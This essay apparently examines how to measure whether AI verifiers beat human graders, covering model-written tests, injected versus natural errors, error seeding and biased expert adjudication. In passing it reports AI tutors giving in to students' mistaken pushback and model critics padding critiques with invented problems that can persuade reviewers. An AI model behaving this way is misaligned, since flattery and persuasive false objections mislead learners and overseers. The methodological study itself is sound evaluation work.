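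This method works only if the trusted implementation is right, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all of HumanEval's reference solutions. They also wrote explicit rules for valid inputs for 83 of the problems, because a program should not fail for mishandling an input it was never meant to accept. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recommends working out some expected results by hand, since results copied from an implementation cannot reveal its mistakes. Its researchers at first attributed all but one of the discrepancies to the model, but on review they found faults in the benchmark instead.

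Language models can also write tests aimed at particular weaknesses. In SWE-ABS, a model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. With the new tests, at least one previously passing patch was rejected on 251 tasks, up from 198. But on 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests by hand.

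Other model-written tests have been much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference patch. In another study they cite, the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Adding tests can therefore remove some false passes but introduce false failures.

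A model that writes tests may misinterpret the task in the same way as the model that wrote the program, and the wrong program can then pass tests that contain the same mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) deliberately creates this situation by giving both models the same false premise, and compares it with giving the test writer a description without it.

Checking only that the reference solution passes would miss most of these faults. *Veritas* (2026) also requires near-misses, such as a correct solution with one step removed, to fail and harmless variants to pass. The harmless variants catch checks that are too strict. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), a model-written check for a customer-service task rejects a permitted, read-only query because the query is not on its list of allowed operations.

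### What tests cannot decide

A failing test does not show where the error is. In the example of the two lists, a programmer could remove the conversion to a set or sort the elements again after it. Either change fixes the bug, so even someone who understands it might not know which line to mark. Finding the mistaken step in the reasoning behind the program is harder still, because the tests check only the program. Unit tests therefore can't be used to score a verifier on whether it finds the first wrong step.

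Tests cannot show that code is secure or easy to maintain. A test can show that one attack fails, but not that every attack will. Two programs that behave identically pass the same tests even if one is clear and the other is unreadable. Crupi and colleagues found that some models rejected working code because it was inefficient. The researchers counted these rejections as errors, although a programmer might have welcomed the advice.

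Passing tests may not even show that a program does the kind of work its users wanted. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes a task on fluid-flow equations in which the three strongest models wrote real solvers, although the checks did not require one. The scores therefore showed that the programs worked with the specified interface, but not that the models could solve the equations.

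The hardest cases are those in which nobody has specified the right behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined an issue about a crash when users save a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. A model's patch stops the crash by discarding the figure's link to its drawing surface, and the link is still missing when the figure is loaded again. The developers' fix keeps the drawing surface available. The issue does not specify which behaviour is right, so more tests would not help until someone decided what users should be able to expect.

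Tests still depend on human judgement, much as a Lean proof depends on someone choosing the right formal statement. But deciding what a program should do with one input is usually easier than judging the whole program, and the decision applies to every program written for the task. Anyone can also read the test and challenge that decision.

When a verifier flags a program that passed its tests, researchers can check whether this is a false alarm by asking the verifier for an input on which the program fails. If the program's result on that input clearly contradicts the task description, the verifier was right and the input can become a new test. If the description doesn't specify the correct result, someone has to decide what the program should do before judging the verifier. A verifier that can't supply such an input may still be right, for example about a security flaw that is hard to trigger.

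## Are deliberately injected errors a fair test?

Injecting errors is a good way to show that a verifier catches mistakes people miss, but it gives a poor estimate of the share of natural mistakes the verifier catches, because those can be much harder or easier to find than injected ones.

An injected-error test starts with correct work and adds a mistake. In the four-step proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t², step 2 expands (t − 1)² to t² − 2t + 1. Suppose a researcher changes this to t² − t + 1. The researcher then knows that step 2 contains an error. If three graders overlook it and a verifier flags it, the verifier's answer counts as correct, whereas it would count as wrong on a benchmark labeled by those graders. The researcher can also give the same altered proofs to other people and compare their sensitivity with the verifier's.

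### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. It tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three runs, but did not strictly enforce this.

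Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically took about fifty minutes per item. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the injected bugs than the contractors did.

McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely outperform the models. The result therefore shows that the models beat the reviewers OpenAI employed, which is a lower standard than beating the best available programmer.

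The rule that a critic must sometimes miss the bug makes the comparison more convincing, because it removes bugs that are easy for models. But it also makes the detection rate depend on how the bugs were selected. Suppose contractors write equal numbers of easy bugs, which the critic catches 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it catches 30% of the time. The critic's overall rate is 60%. If the rule is strictly enforced, 27% of the easy bugs (1 − 0.9³) and 97% of the hard ones remain, so the same critic's rate falls to 43%.

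A critic can also catch more bugs by complaining more. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to mention the injected bug, but also more likely to contain trivial or invented problems. Critiques that contractors wrote themselves had far fewer of these problems than the models' critiques did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions had fewer of them than the originals.

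CriticGPT also found natural errors that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to a contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, and a confident critique can persuade a reader of a fault that isn't there. Still, this is more direct evidence about natural errors than results on injected bugs.

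### Injected and natural errors

McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, which were less severe than the injected bugs and easier for people to find. But a person had already found every bug in this set, since the researchers chose cases in which a contractor had given the code a low score and described a clear problem. Neither set includes natural bugs that nobody has noticed, which matter most for a verifier that may be better than its graders.

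CriticGPT was trained mostly on data with injected bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. So it outperformed ChatGPT by more on injected bugs than on natural ones. It could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs without an extra search step that made its critiques longer.

Critics did worse still on hard competition problems. McAleese and colleagues paired ChatGPT solutions that passed the tests with others that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. Getting a correct solution to each problem had taken many attempts, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique, which the researchers suspect was too few to find the bugs.

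Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison of injected and natural errors in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained injected errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then gave each model partial solutions that ended in an error and checked whether it recognised the error in its next step. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

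| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

On multiplication, the gap was more than 40 points for both Gemma 3 and the third model, Llama 3.2.

The injected errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues modelled them on mistakes that similar models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To test this, they took 100 natural multiplication errors per model and generated 10,000 injected errors at the same point in the solution. At least 95% of the natural errors matched one of the injected errors digit for digit.

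The gap probably arises because injected errors fall at random places, while a model's natural errors fall where its arithmetic is weak. A close copy of the model is likely to be weak there too, which is the problem of shared errors again. The gap may be much smaller for a strong verifier that reads another developer's proofs, so these percentages are limited evidence about current verifiers in general. But they show that an injected error can look exactly like a natural one and still be much easier for a particular verifier to catch.

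Using injected errors can reverse a comparison between a verifier and human graders. Suppose the verifier catches 90% of injected errors and the graders catch 60%. If the verifier is half as likely to catch a natural error as an injected one, but the graders are equally likely to catch either, the verifier catches 45% of natural errors and the graders catch 60%.

### Estimating how many errors remain

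Injected errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a verifier has missed, which Castillo-Ramirez could not tell from his five confirmed flags. Software engineers call this old method error seeding. Suppose a team injects 100 errors into a program, and reviewers find 80 of them along with 40 natural errors. If the natural errors are as easy to find as the injected ones, the reviewers have found 80% of the natural errors too. The program therefore had 40 / 0.8 = 50 natural errors, and ten remain.

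If natural errors are only half as easy to find, the reviewers have found 40% of them, so the true number is 100 and 60 remain. In general:

total natural errors = natural errors found / (r × share of injected errors found)

The ratio r is the detection rate for natural errors divided by the rate for injected ones. For Qwen2.5 on multiplication, r was 0.78, which would give an estimate of 64 natural errors. For Gemma 3 it was 0.24, which would give more than 200. Chance variation in the 80% detection rate matters little by comparison. The rate's 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, which gives 45 to 56 natural errors if r is 1.

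Measuring r requires a set of natural errors known independently of the reviewers. For example, a researcher could inject errors into the preprints in MathErrataBench and compare how often a verifier finds them with how often it finds the errors the authors later corrected. Someone also has to confirm the natural errors the reviewers report. If eight of the 40 reported errors are false alarms, the estimate falls from 50 to 40.

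### Choosing which errors to inject

The choice of errors can decide which verifier looks best. *PRMBench* (2025), like ProcessBench, tests step-by-step checking of mathematics in ordinary language. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for proofs written in Lean. Each of its 250 items pairs a correct proof with a wrong one. A model gets credit only if it picks the correct proof in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers made the wrong proofs in five ways, with 50 items for each.

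| Wrong proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct proof with one small change | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| A failed proof with comments defending it | 52% | 44% | 34% |
| Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| A proof with a typical mistake, written to order | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| A long, elaborate wrong proof | 60% | 20% | 2% |

Only the small changes inject errors into correct proofs. The failed proofs came from theorem-proving models, so their underlying errors are natural. Noticing Python code requires no mathematics, and it accounts for much of the score of CompassJudger, a model trained to compare answers. CompassJudger scores 35.2% overall but would score 19%, below chance, without the Python items.

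Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, but it had also written the wrong versions in all five categories, and a model may be unusually good at recognising its own errors. Ulusan and colleagues chose a general-purpose model to write the wrong versions so as not to favour the typical mistakes of any one theorem prover.

Omitted steps are particularly hard to find, because nothing on the page is false. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this on explanations of moral judgements about images. Some explanations were sound, and others had an injected contradiction, an invented detail or an omission. The 800 crowd workers flagged 69% of explanations with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with omissions. They also flagged 16% of the sound ones.

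For models, the results on omissions depended heavily on the prompt. The F1 scores here are calculated from the other two columns.

| Prompt | Omissions detected | Sound explanations flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 31% | 20% | 44.7 |
| Lists the types of error | 79% | 20% | 79.5 |
| Asks specifically about omissions | 90% | 50% | 64.3 |

A study that reported only sensitivity would favour the last prompt. The prompt that lists error types does best overall, but it lists exactly the types the researchers injected. That advantage may not carry over to other work, where natural errors may be of a type that nobody thought to list.

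Omissions were also the most common type of error in models' unedited explanations. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type would therefore make both people and models look better at finding natural errors than they are.

The same question of fit arises with VERA, a system that audits language models' reasoning about security flaws in code. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) have the model fill in a structured record of the variables, memory operations, execution paths and verdict, which VERA checks mostly by fixed rules. Because the records have a standard format, a program can inject errors into them. Hu and colleagues use 13 methods, such as deleting a step, reversing the verdict or adding a reference to an undeclared path.

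VERA caught every injected error in which an operation changed the state of memory wrongly. Given the same records and checks, GPT-4.1 caught between 0% and 50% of them, depending on the type of security flaw, while another language model, Mistral Large, caught them all. Results were much less consistent for unsupported assumptions, which VERA also needs a language model to detect. When it used GPT-4.1, VERA caught only 20% to 47% of them.

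VERA's rules are well suited to catching some of the injected errors. Two of the three methods for injecting a path error add a reference to an undeclared path, which is what VERA's path check looks for, and VERA caught all the injected path errors. But when GPT-4.1 listed the errors in 3,000 unaltered records, it reported an undeclared path 36 times and a vaguely described path 1,988 times.

Hu and colleagues reply that their injected errors represent real failures, because nearly all of the 41,365 error reports that three language models made on these records fit VERA's eight categories. This is good evidence that the categories cover the errors those models noticed, but it doesn't show that the injected errors are as common or as hard to find as natural errors in the same category. The types of error that Wu and colleagues injected also covered nearly all the natural errors, but their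 models missed most of the natural errors in some tests.

The paper's headline figure, that ordinary language-model judges miss 87% of reasoning errors, is measured against VERA's own flags, not injected errors. This has the same circularity as scoring against human labels, because it assumes the program is right instead of the graders.

### Faults in the original and in the edit

Injection works only if the original is correct. If ten of a benchmark's 100 unaltered proofs contain errors that nobody has noticed, a perfect verifier will reject those ten, and its measured specificity will be 90%. An altered proof may also contain a natural error before the injected one, and a verifier that correctly identifies the earlier error gets no credit. Injecting errors makes measured sensitivity less dependent on what graders notice, but measured specificity still depends on whether someone judged the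 originals correctly.

Hu and colleagues exclude errors that were in a record before they altered it. However, they preferred to start from records in which VERA had found no errors, and otherwise used ones with only minor warnings. This probably helps explain why VERA's rule-based checks raised almost no false alarms. If a language model flagged a real error that VERA had missed, that could be counted as a false alarm. But some of the false alarms were genuine. In one record, GPT-4.1 flagged a change of memory state that appeared in neither the record nor the code.

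Running a verifier on both the original and the altered version would help. If it flags the same problem in both, that problem is not the injected error, and an expert can check whether the original was faulty.

The edit can also fail to create an error. Deleting step 3 from the proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² leaves an argument that most readers would accept, because step 3 only combines steps 1 and 2. A verifier that passed the shortened proof would be marked as missing an omission. Park and colleagues point out that their readers may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. Two annotators confirmed that the intended error was present in 95.8% of the study's altered explanations.

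For formal proofs, a program can make this check. Ulusan and colleagues confirmed that Lean accepted every correct proof and rejected every wrong one, except for the Python items, which Lean cannot check. Unlike in LeanPRM, a rejection here establishes that the proof is wrong, because the model has to judge the Lean proof itself.

An edit can leave traces that make the error easier to find. If step 2 of the proof now has t² − t + 1 but step 3 still has t² − 2t + 1, a verifier can detect the mismatch without expanding the square. Changing the later steps to match removes this clue, but the proof then ends with t ≤ 1 + t², which is not the stated theorem. When Wu and colleagues had language models inject the errors, the text often included a statement that a mistake was being made, or the mistake looked unnatural.

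McAleese and colleagues looked for traces of the injection by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, which suggests there were no obvious clues. Larger models did better, but they could have been recognising the bugs rather than traces of the injection. In the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs, so they were probably not relying on the same clues as that model.

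### Flawed solutions marked by experts

Another approach is to have experts mark the errors in flawed solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets with such annotations. Three of them, on mathematics, science and programming, still use injected errors, which GPT-4 drafted. Experts revised most of the flawed science solutions to make the errors subtler, and the altered programs failed the programming benchmark's own tests.

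Checking cut the mathematics set from 187 expert-written solutions to 95. Some of the originals contained mistakes or were too brief to verify, and in other cases GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the remaining altered solutions reach the right answer despite a serious calculation error.

Like LeanPRM, the medical set uses natural errors, which models made without being asked to. The medical errors come from GPT-4's answers to exam questions. The fifth dataset, CELS, covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Its errors are only partly natural because the researchers had models argue for both possible answers to each question, so half of the arguments are for an answer that is wrong according to the official key.

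Without injected errors, the labels again depend on what experts notice. Two doctors reviewed the 2,383 sentences in the surgery arguments. Both objected to 598, and only one objected to another 479, which Recchia and colleagues labelled ambiguous. For 97 of the 319 questions in the medical set, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. The researchers marked those questions as unreliable and left them out of their main results.

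Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*. The best F1 for telling sound solutions from flawed ones was 93.7 on the natural medical errors and 79.9 on the injected science errors. The subjects differ too much for a clean comparison, but the gap suggests that injected errors can be difficult to detect when experts write them. A single clinician scored 54.8 on the medical set, far below the best model, though Recchia and colleagues note that a panel might have done better.

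The flawed science solutions all end in a wrong answer, so a verifier that can solve the problem itself can reject them without finding the mistake. When models had to identify the first error, the best one succeeded on 69.1% of the flawed solutions. The older model o3 managed only 78.5% even when given the correct solution for comparison, so there was some disagreement about which error came first even though the errors had been injected.

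One task in the programming set avoids this shortcut by using arguments that correctly say whether a program works but give faulty reasons. The best model identified the experts' objection in 40.1% of these arguments. The human baseline was 26.4%, so the experts often didn't identify the same problem.

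## What does expert adjudication of disagreements settle?

An expert who rules on the items where a verifier and the labels disagree can settle which of the two has more errors. These rulings can't show how accurate either one is, because the expert never sees the errors they share.

Reviewing only the disagreements is popular because it saves expert time. Verifier A, from the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts, disagrees with the labels on 132 items. If each item were a proof that took 90 minutes to grade, the average in Hard2Verify, an expert could rule on the disagreements in about 200 hours, compared with 1,500 hours to re-grade everything. Each ruling is also useful, because when the verifier and the label disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong.

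### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers have used the same shortcut, called discrepant analysis, to compare a new test with an imperfect older one. They give a third test only to patients whose first two results conflict, then recompute the new test's accuracy. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on judging tests without a perfect reference and reported that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased.

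The bias appears even if an expert who never errs rules on all of verifier A's disagreements with the labels and, separately, on all of verifier B's.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements, which the expert never sees | 868 | 910 |
| Disagreements decided for the verifier | 96 | 50 |
| Disagreements decided for the graders | 36 | 40 |
| Verifier's accuracy after adjudication | 96.4% | 96.0% |
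| Verifier's true accuracy | 96% | 91% |
| Graders' accuracy after adjudication | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| Graders' true accuracy | 90% | 90% |

B now looks almost as good as A, because its 50 shared errors all count as correct. With a perfect expert:

accuracy after adjudication = true accuracy + (shared errors / items)

When researchers adjudicate one verifier's disagreements in this way, its score can rise but not fall, because every agreement still counts as a success and any disagreement the expert decides in its favor becomes one too. Even an expert who tossed a coin for each disagreement would, on average, raise B's score from 91.0% to 95.5%. A higher score after adjudication is therefore not in itself evidence that the labels were wrong.

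Adjudication still gives the correct difference in accuracy between a verifier and its graders, because the errors they share inflate both scores equally. B's lead over the graders is one point in both true accuracy and adjudicated score, and A's is six points in both. The expert can find this difference just by counting the disagreements each side got right.

### Checking some of the agreements

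The expert can fix this by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In a sample of 200, we would expect about 11 errors for B and one for A. B's 11 errors would imply about 50 among all 910 of its agreements, which brings its estimated accuracy back down to 91%. The sampling error is considerable, with a 95% interval for B of about 87% to 93%. But A's interval would be 94% to 96%, so the sample would be enough to separate the two verifiers.

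Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions of discrepant analysis that sample agreements in this way, but say more research is needed to establish whether they reduce the bias enough. A random sample gives the right estimate on average if the expert is perfect, but a real expert will also miss some of the errors that the verifier and the grader share.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether AI tutors stop correcting a misconception when the student pushes back, for example by saying that the teacher's notes support it. Two language models judged 4,529 of the tutors' replies and disagreed about 530. The researchers ruled on all 530 and decided that the tutor had given in to the student in 520 of them.

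They also reviewed a random sample of 100 replies on which the judges agreed. Of the 98 usable replies, they overturned the judges' verdict on 10, all of them passes. The roughly 3,900 agreed replies outside the sample kept the judges' label, and the study reports that the tutors gave in 14.1% of the time. If the judges were wrong equally often outside the sample, they missed about 400 failures, and the tutors actually gave in about 23% of the time (19% to 30%, allowing for sampling error). Kasneci and Kasneci warn that disagreement between the judges shows only part of the uncertainty.

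### Whose disagreements go to the expert

A study that compares several verifiers can find many shared errors without sampling if it pools the disagreements. The expert rules on every item where any verifier contradicts the label, and the study then scores all the verifiers against the corrected labels. Verifier A shares only four errors with the graders, so it contradicts the label on at least 46 of the 50 items where verifier B and the graders are both wrong. After pooling, B would score at most 91.4% and A at most 96.4%, and the true five-point gap between them would reappear.

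*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined labels for whether news summaries contain claims that the article does not support. Two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the summaries in two datasets, and two of the researchers then adjudicated 141 cases in which the models and the label did not all agree. In 26 of these, the researchers confirmed an error that only Gemini had flagged. Because GPT-5 Mini agreed with the label in those cases, adjudicating only its disagreements with the label would have missed all 26.

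On the smaller dataset, adjudication raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. These figures still depend on the assumption that all the unanimous items, about 83% of the dataset, were correctly labelled. When the two adjudicators could not agree, the final label was decided by majority vote among the adjudicators, the original label and the two models. Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the test under evaluation is part of the reference.

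Pooling keeps the comparison fair only between verifiers in the pool. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured what happens to verifiers outside it. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers, followed by GPT-5, looked for factual errors in short sections of chatbot answers to medical questions. Of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim, 834 went to adjudicators, mostly because the first annotators disagreed or because only GPT-5 had found an error.

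GPT-5's measured precision, the share of its flags that were right, rose from 2% to 90% after medical experts ruled on the disagreements. The 2% was measured against the sections on which the first annotators were unanimous, and they had unanimously found an error in only six. The 90% was measured against the reference that included the experts' rulings. On that reference, GPT-5 found 71% of the errors and an individual first annotator found 21%.

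Cecil and Freedman then ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt and scored the new runs against the finished reference:

| | Precision | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the run that helped build the reference | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5, median of nine new runs | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 83% | 59% |

The model and prompt had not changed, so the drop in precision probably comes mostly from how the researchers built the reference. An adjudicator reviewed the original run's flags on sections the annotators had passed, but a new run's flags on sections outside the pool automatically counted as false alarms. Cecil and Freedman suspect that some of these flags are right. Every run's share of errors found is probably too high, because nobody adjudicated the other 907 sections and any errors there are missing from the total.

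One precaution is to exclude from the ranking any model that helped select labels for review. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used four language models to find suspect labels in 1,749 fact-checking items, then left those four out of the comparison. After the researchers corrected the labels they judged wrong and removed ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. Excluding the four models removes their direct advantage, but another model that tends to disagree with the same labels may still benefit.

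### Confirming an error is easier than ruling one out

As with the errors in published papers, an expert can often confirm a mistake that they would not have found. The blog Lemmata describes an example from the 2024 Putnam competition, which asked for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Only n = 1 works. For n ≥ 3, one can show that a, b and c must all be even, which is impossible once their common factors have been divided out. OpenAI's older model o3-mini wrongly claimed that the same argument also covers n = 2.

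The last step of the argument needs 3bⁿ to be divisible by 8. Since b is even, this is always true when n is at least 3. But it fails for n = 2 and b = 2, where the term is 12. This counterexample is a witness to the error, meaning a specific fact that anyone can check without working through the rest of the proof. o3-mini graded the solution four times and gave it full marks each time. The blog's author found that, once the error was known, it was very easy to tell whether a critique had identified it.

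The experts' "valid" labels in AdvancedMathBench deserved less trust than their "invalid" ones, because an expert can support an "invalid" label by pointing to a specific error, but no single step shows that a proof is free of errors.

When a verifier and a grader disagree about whether a proof is sound, one of them is claiming that it contains an error. If an expert confirms the error, the proof is unsound and the disagreement is settled. An expert who rejects the claim has ruled out only that error, and the proof may still be wrong somewhere else.

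This also makes agreements slower to check than disagreements. When a verifier flags step 5 of a proof, the expert can start there and may finish in minutes. When the verifier and the graders have both passed a proof, the expert has no flagged step to start from and has to read it all. Checking 200 such proofs at 90 minutes each would take 300 hours, longer than fully re-grading all 132 of A's disagreements. The expert is also more likely to miss a flaw in these proofs. If B's shared errors were all flaws that the verifier and the graders had overlooked, an expert who caught 80% of them would find about nine in the sample instead of 11.

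### What the adjudicator sees

Adjudicators who know which verdict came from the benchmark and which from a model may favour one of them. Hiding this information (blinding) is simplest when the verifier gives no reasons. The two main judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) were GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities but no text. The researchers took 990 items from three benchmarks and selected all 163 on which at least one judge contradicted the label. They added 20 controls on which both judges matched the label.

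A member of the team ruled on all 183 items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and without knowing which items were controls. For items that asked which of two answers was better, the researchers also shuffled the answers. This annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but not a language model.

| Benchmark | Disagreements between the judges | Decided for GPT-6 Astra | Decided for JEV | Undecided |
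|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (which of two difficult answers is correct) | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 |
| RewardBench (which of two responses is better) | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| HaluEval (whether evidence supports an answer) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

On JudgeBench, the rulings confirmed the large lead that the original labels gave GPT-6 Astra. On HaluEval, they reversed the order. JEV had led by 87.5% to 86.7%, but after the corrections GPT-6 Astra led by 98.3% to 95.8%. Most of the change in scores came from 26 answers on which both judges had contradicted the label. The experts ruled against the label in 24 of them, which helped both judges equally, so the reversal came from answers on which the judges disagreed.

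The blinding was careful, but 20 controls were too few to reveal much about shared errors. The final rulings matched the label on 18 of them and were undecided on the other two. Although no wrong label was found among the 20, up to about 14% of the agreements could still be wrong. The researchers had planned a second human reading but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. An author who had already seen the overall results decided the 39 items on which the model and the annotator differed. Where the two agreed, the annotator's ruling stood, so an error they shared would have gone unnoticed.

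When the verifier gives reasons, complete blinding hides them from the expert. An expert who reads a long proof without the verifier's objection may overlook the same gap as the graders, and then rule against a verifier that was right. Showing the objection avoids this problem, but a fluent objection can persuade the expert even if it is wrong.

Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged each section twice, first on their own and then after reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5. At first they found no error in 22% of cases. After reading the comments, they changed more than a third of those judgements to "error", usually a minor one. They may have learned something from the comments or deferred to them. The scoring also counted an error recorded at either stage, so an expert who withdrew an objection after reading the comments would still have counted as finding an error.

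The second group of adjudicators, professional fact-checkers, had to look for published evidence. They upheld fewer of the first annotators' objections than the medical experts did. The annotators' precision was 75% under the fact-checkers' rulings and 87% under the medical experts'. Cecil and Freedman think the comments may have swayed the medical experts more, though the experts' clinical knowledge could also explain the difference.

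While judging the verdicts, the adjudicators in Atasoy and colleagues' study could see the original label, each model's verdict and reasons, and any passage the model had marked as unsupported. According to the paper's breakdown of the rulings, they found an error in 94 of the 101 cases where at least one model had marked a passage. They found an error in 13 of the 40 cases where neither model had marked a passage and only the original label indicated an error.

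We would expect roughly this result if the models had pointed out real errors that people could confirm, but also if the adjudicators tended to accept any objection that came with a highlighted passage and an explanation. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because nobody ruled on the same cases without seeing the models' reasons.

Seo and colleagues' procedure made persuasion even more likely. They started with items on which at least one of their four models contradicted the label, then kept only those where the written reasoning had passed three further model-based checks. People then judged whether that reasoning was correct, and decided that 117 of the 344 remaining labels were wrong and that the model was wrong in 68 cases. The filter saved a great deal of work, but it also meant that people saw the models' most convincing objections.

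An expert's tendency to accept bad objections matters most when researchers are testing whether a verifier is better than its graders. Suppose a verifier wrongly objects to 100 sound proofs and the expert accepts 10 of the objections. The verifier then gets credit for finding 10 errors that the graders missed, although none of them exists. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by mixing in objections they know to be wrong and counting how many the expert accepts. They could also rewrite the graders' and the verifier's reasons in the same style, so that the expert sees both without knowing which came from a model.

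Even trained adjudicators often disagree. Two medical experts reviewed the same section in 114 cases and gave the same verdict in 92 (81%). But in 90 of those 92, both said "error", and two people who say "error" nearly every time will usually agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat a single ruling as one more opinion about the section rather than as the final truth.

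### Disputes about the rules

Some disagreements have no answer until somebody chooses a rule. *AutoVerifier* gives the example of whether 1 + 3.14 is the same answer as 1 + π. 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, but may be acceptable in an applied problem where rounding is expected. Even an expert who knows all the mathematics can't say who was right without knowing whether the question called for an exact or a rounded value.

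The same difficulty affects Olympiad proofs. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench and passed a proof only if all three passed it. This panel disagreed with the human grader on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then re-graded 40 of those without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the panel on 18.

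GPT-5.5 sided with the panel in 45% of its rulings and with the human graders slightly more often, so the rulings do not suggest that the panel was better than the human graders. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, GPT-5.5 should have favoured the panel, yet it did not. The sample contained a disproportionate number of proofs that the panel had passed, and adjusting for this raises the panel's share to about 48%.

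GPT-5.5's decisions often depended on a single convention, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The grading scale caused other disagreements. Human graders could give any mark from 0 to 7, and 6 was a pass, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the panel passed and the human grader failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. A model that judged such a proof mostly right but incomplete had to give it 1 or 6. Grayzel concludes that the disagreements are not mostly clear-cut mistakes by the models.

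Graders can look careless when the adjudicator follows a different rule. Cecil and Freedman's first annotators did not have to check references, but the medical experts who reviewed the annotations could count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy. Cecil and Freedman also applied their method to MedExpert, an existing set of labelled medical answers. Experts upheld GPT-5's objection in 51 of 65 sections that the original labels treated as correct. Some of the errors were potentially harmful, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test during pregnancy. Others, such as a claim about whether the procedure uses stirrups, may have been outside what MedExpert's annotators were looking for. Cecil and Freedman therefore say their result is not an audit of MedExpert under its own rules.

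It helps to let adjudicators leave cases undecided and to report how many they left. Seo and colleagues classed 159 of their 344 inspected items as ambiguous. In one, the article calls a football club "United" and the statement calls it the "Red Devils", so the verdict depends on whether a checker may use outside knowledge that both names mean Manchester United. Li and colleagues left 36 of their 183 items undecided, so readers can test how much their conclusions depend on those cases. If all 11 undecided disagreements on JudgeBench went to JEV, GPT-6 Astra would still win by 57 to 12. On RewardBench, the same assumption would shrink its lead to 17 against 12, which could easily be chance.

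## How could a study show that a verifier beats its graders?

A study could have the verifier and unaided graders judge the same items, then ask other experts to rule on every disagreement and on a random sample of the agreements. People would still give the final verdicts, but they would often only have to judge a specific objection.

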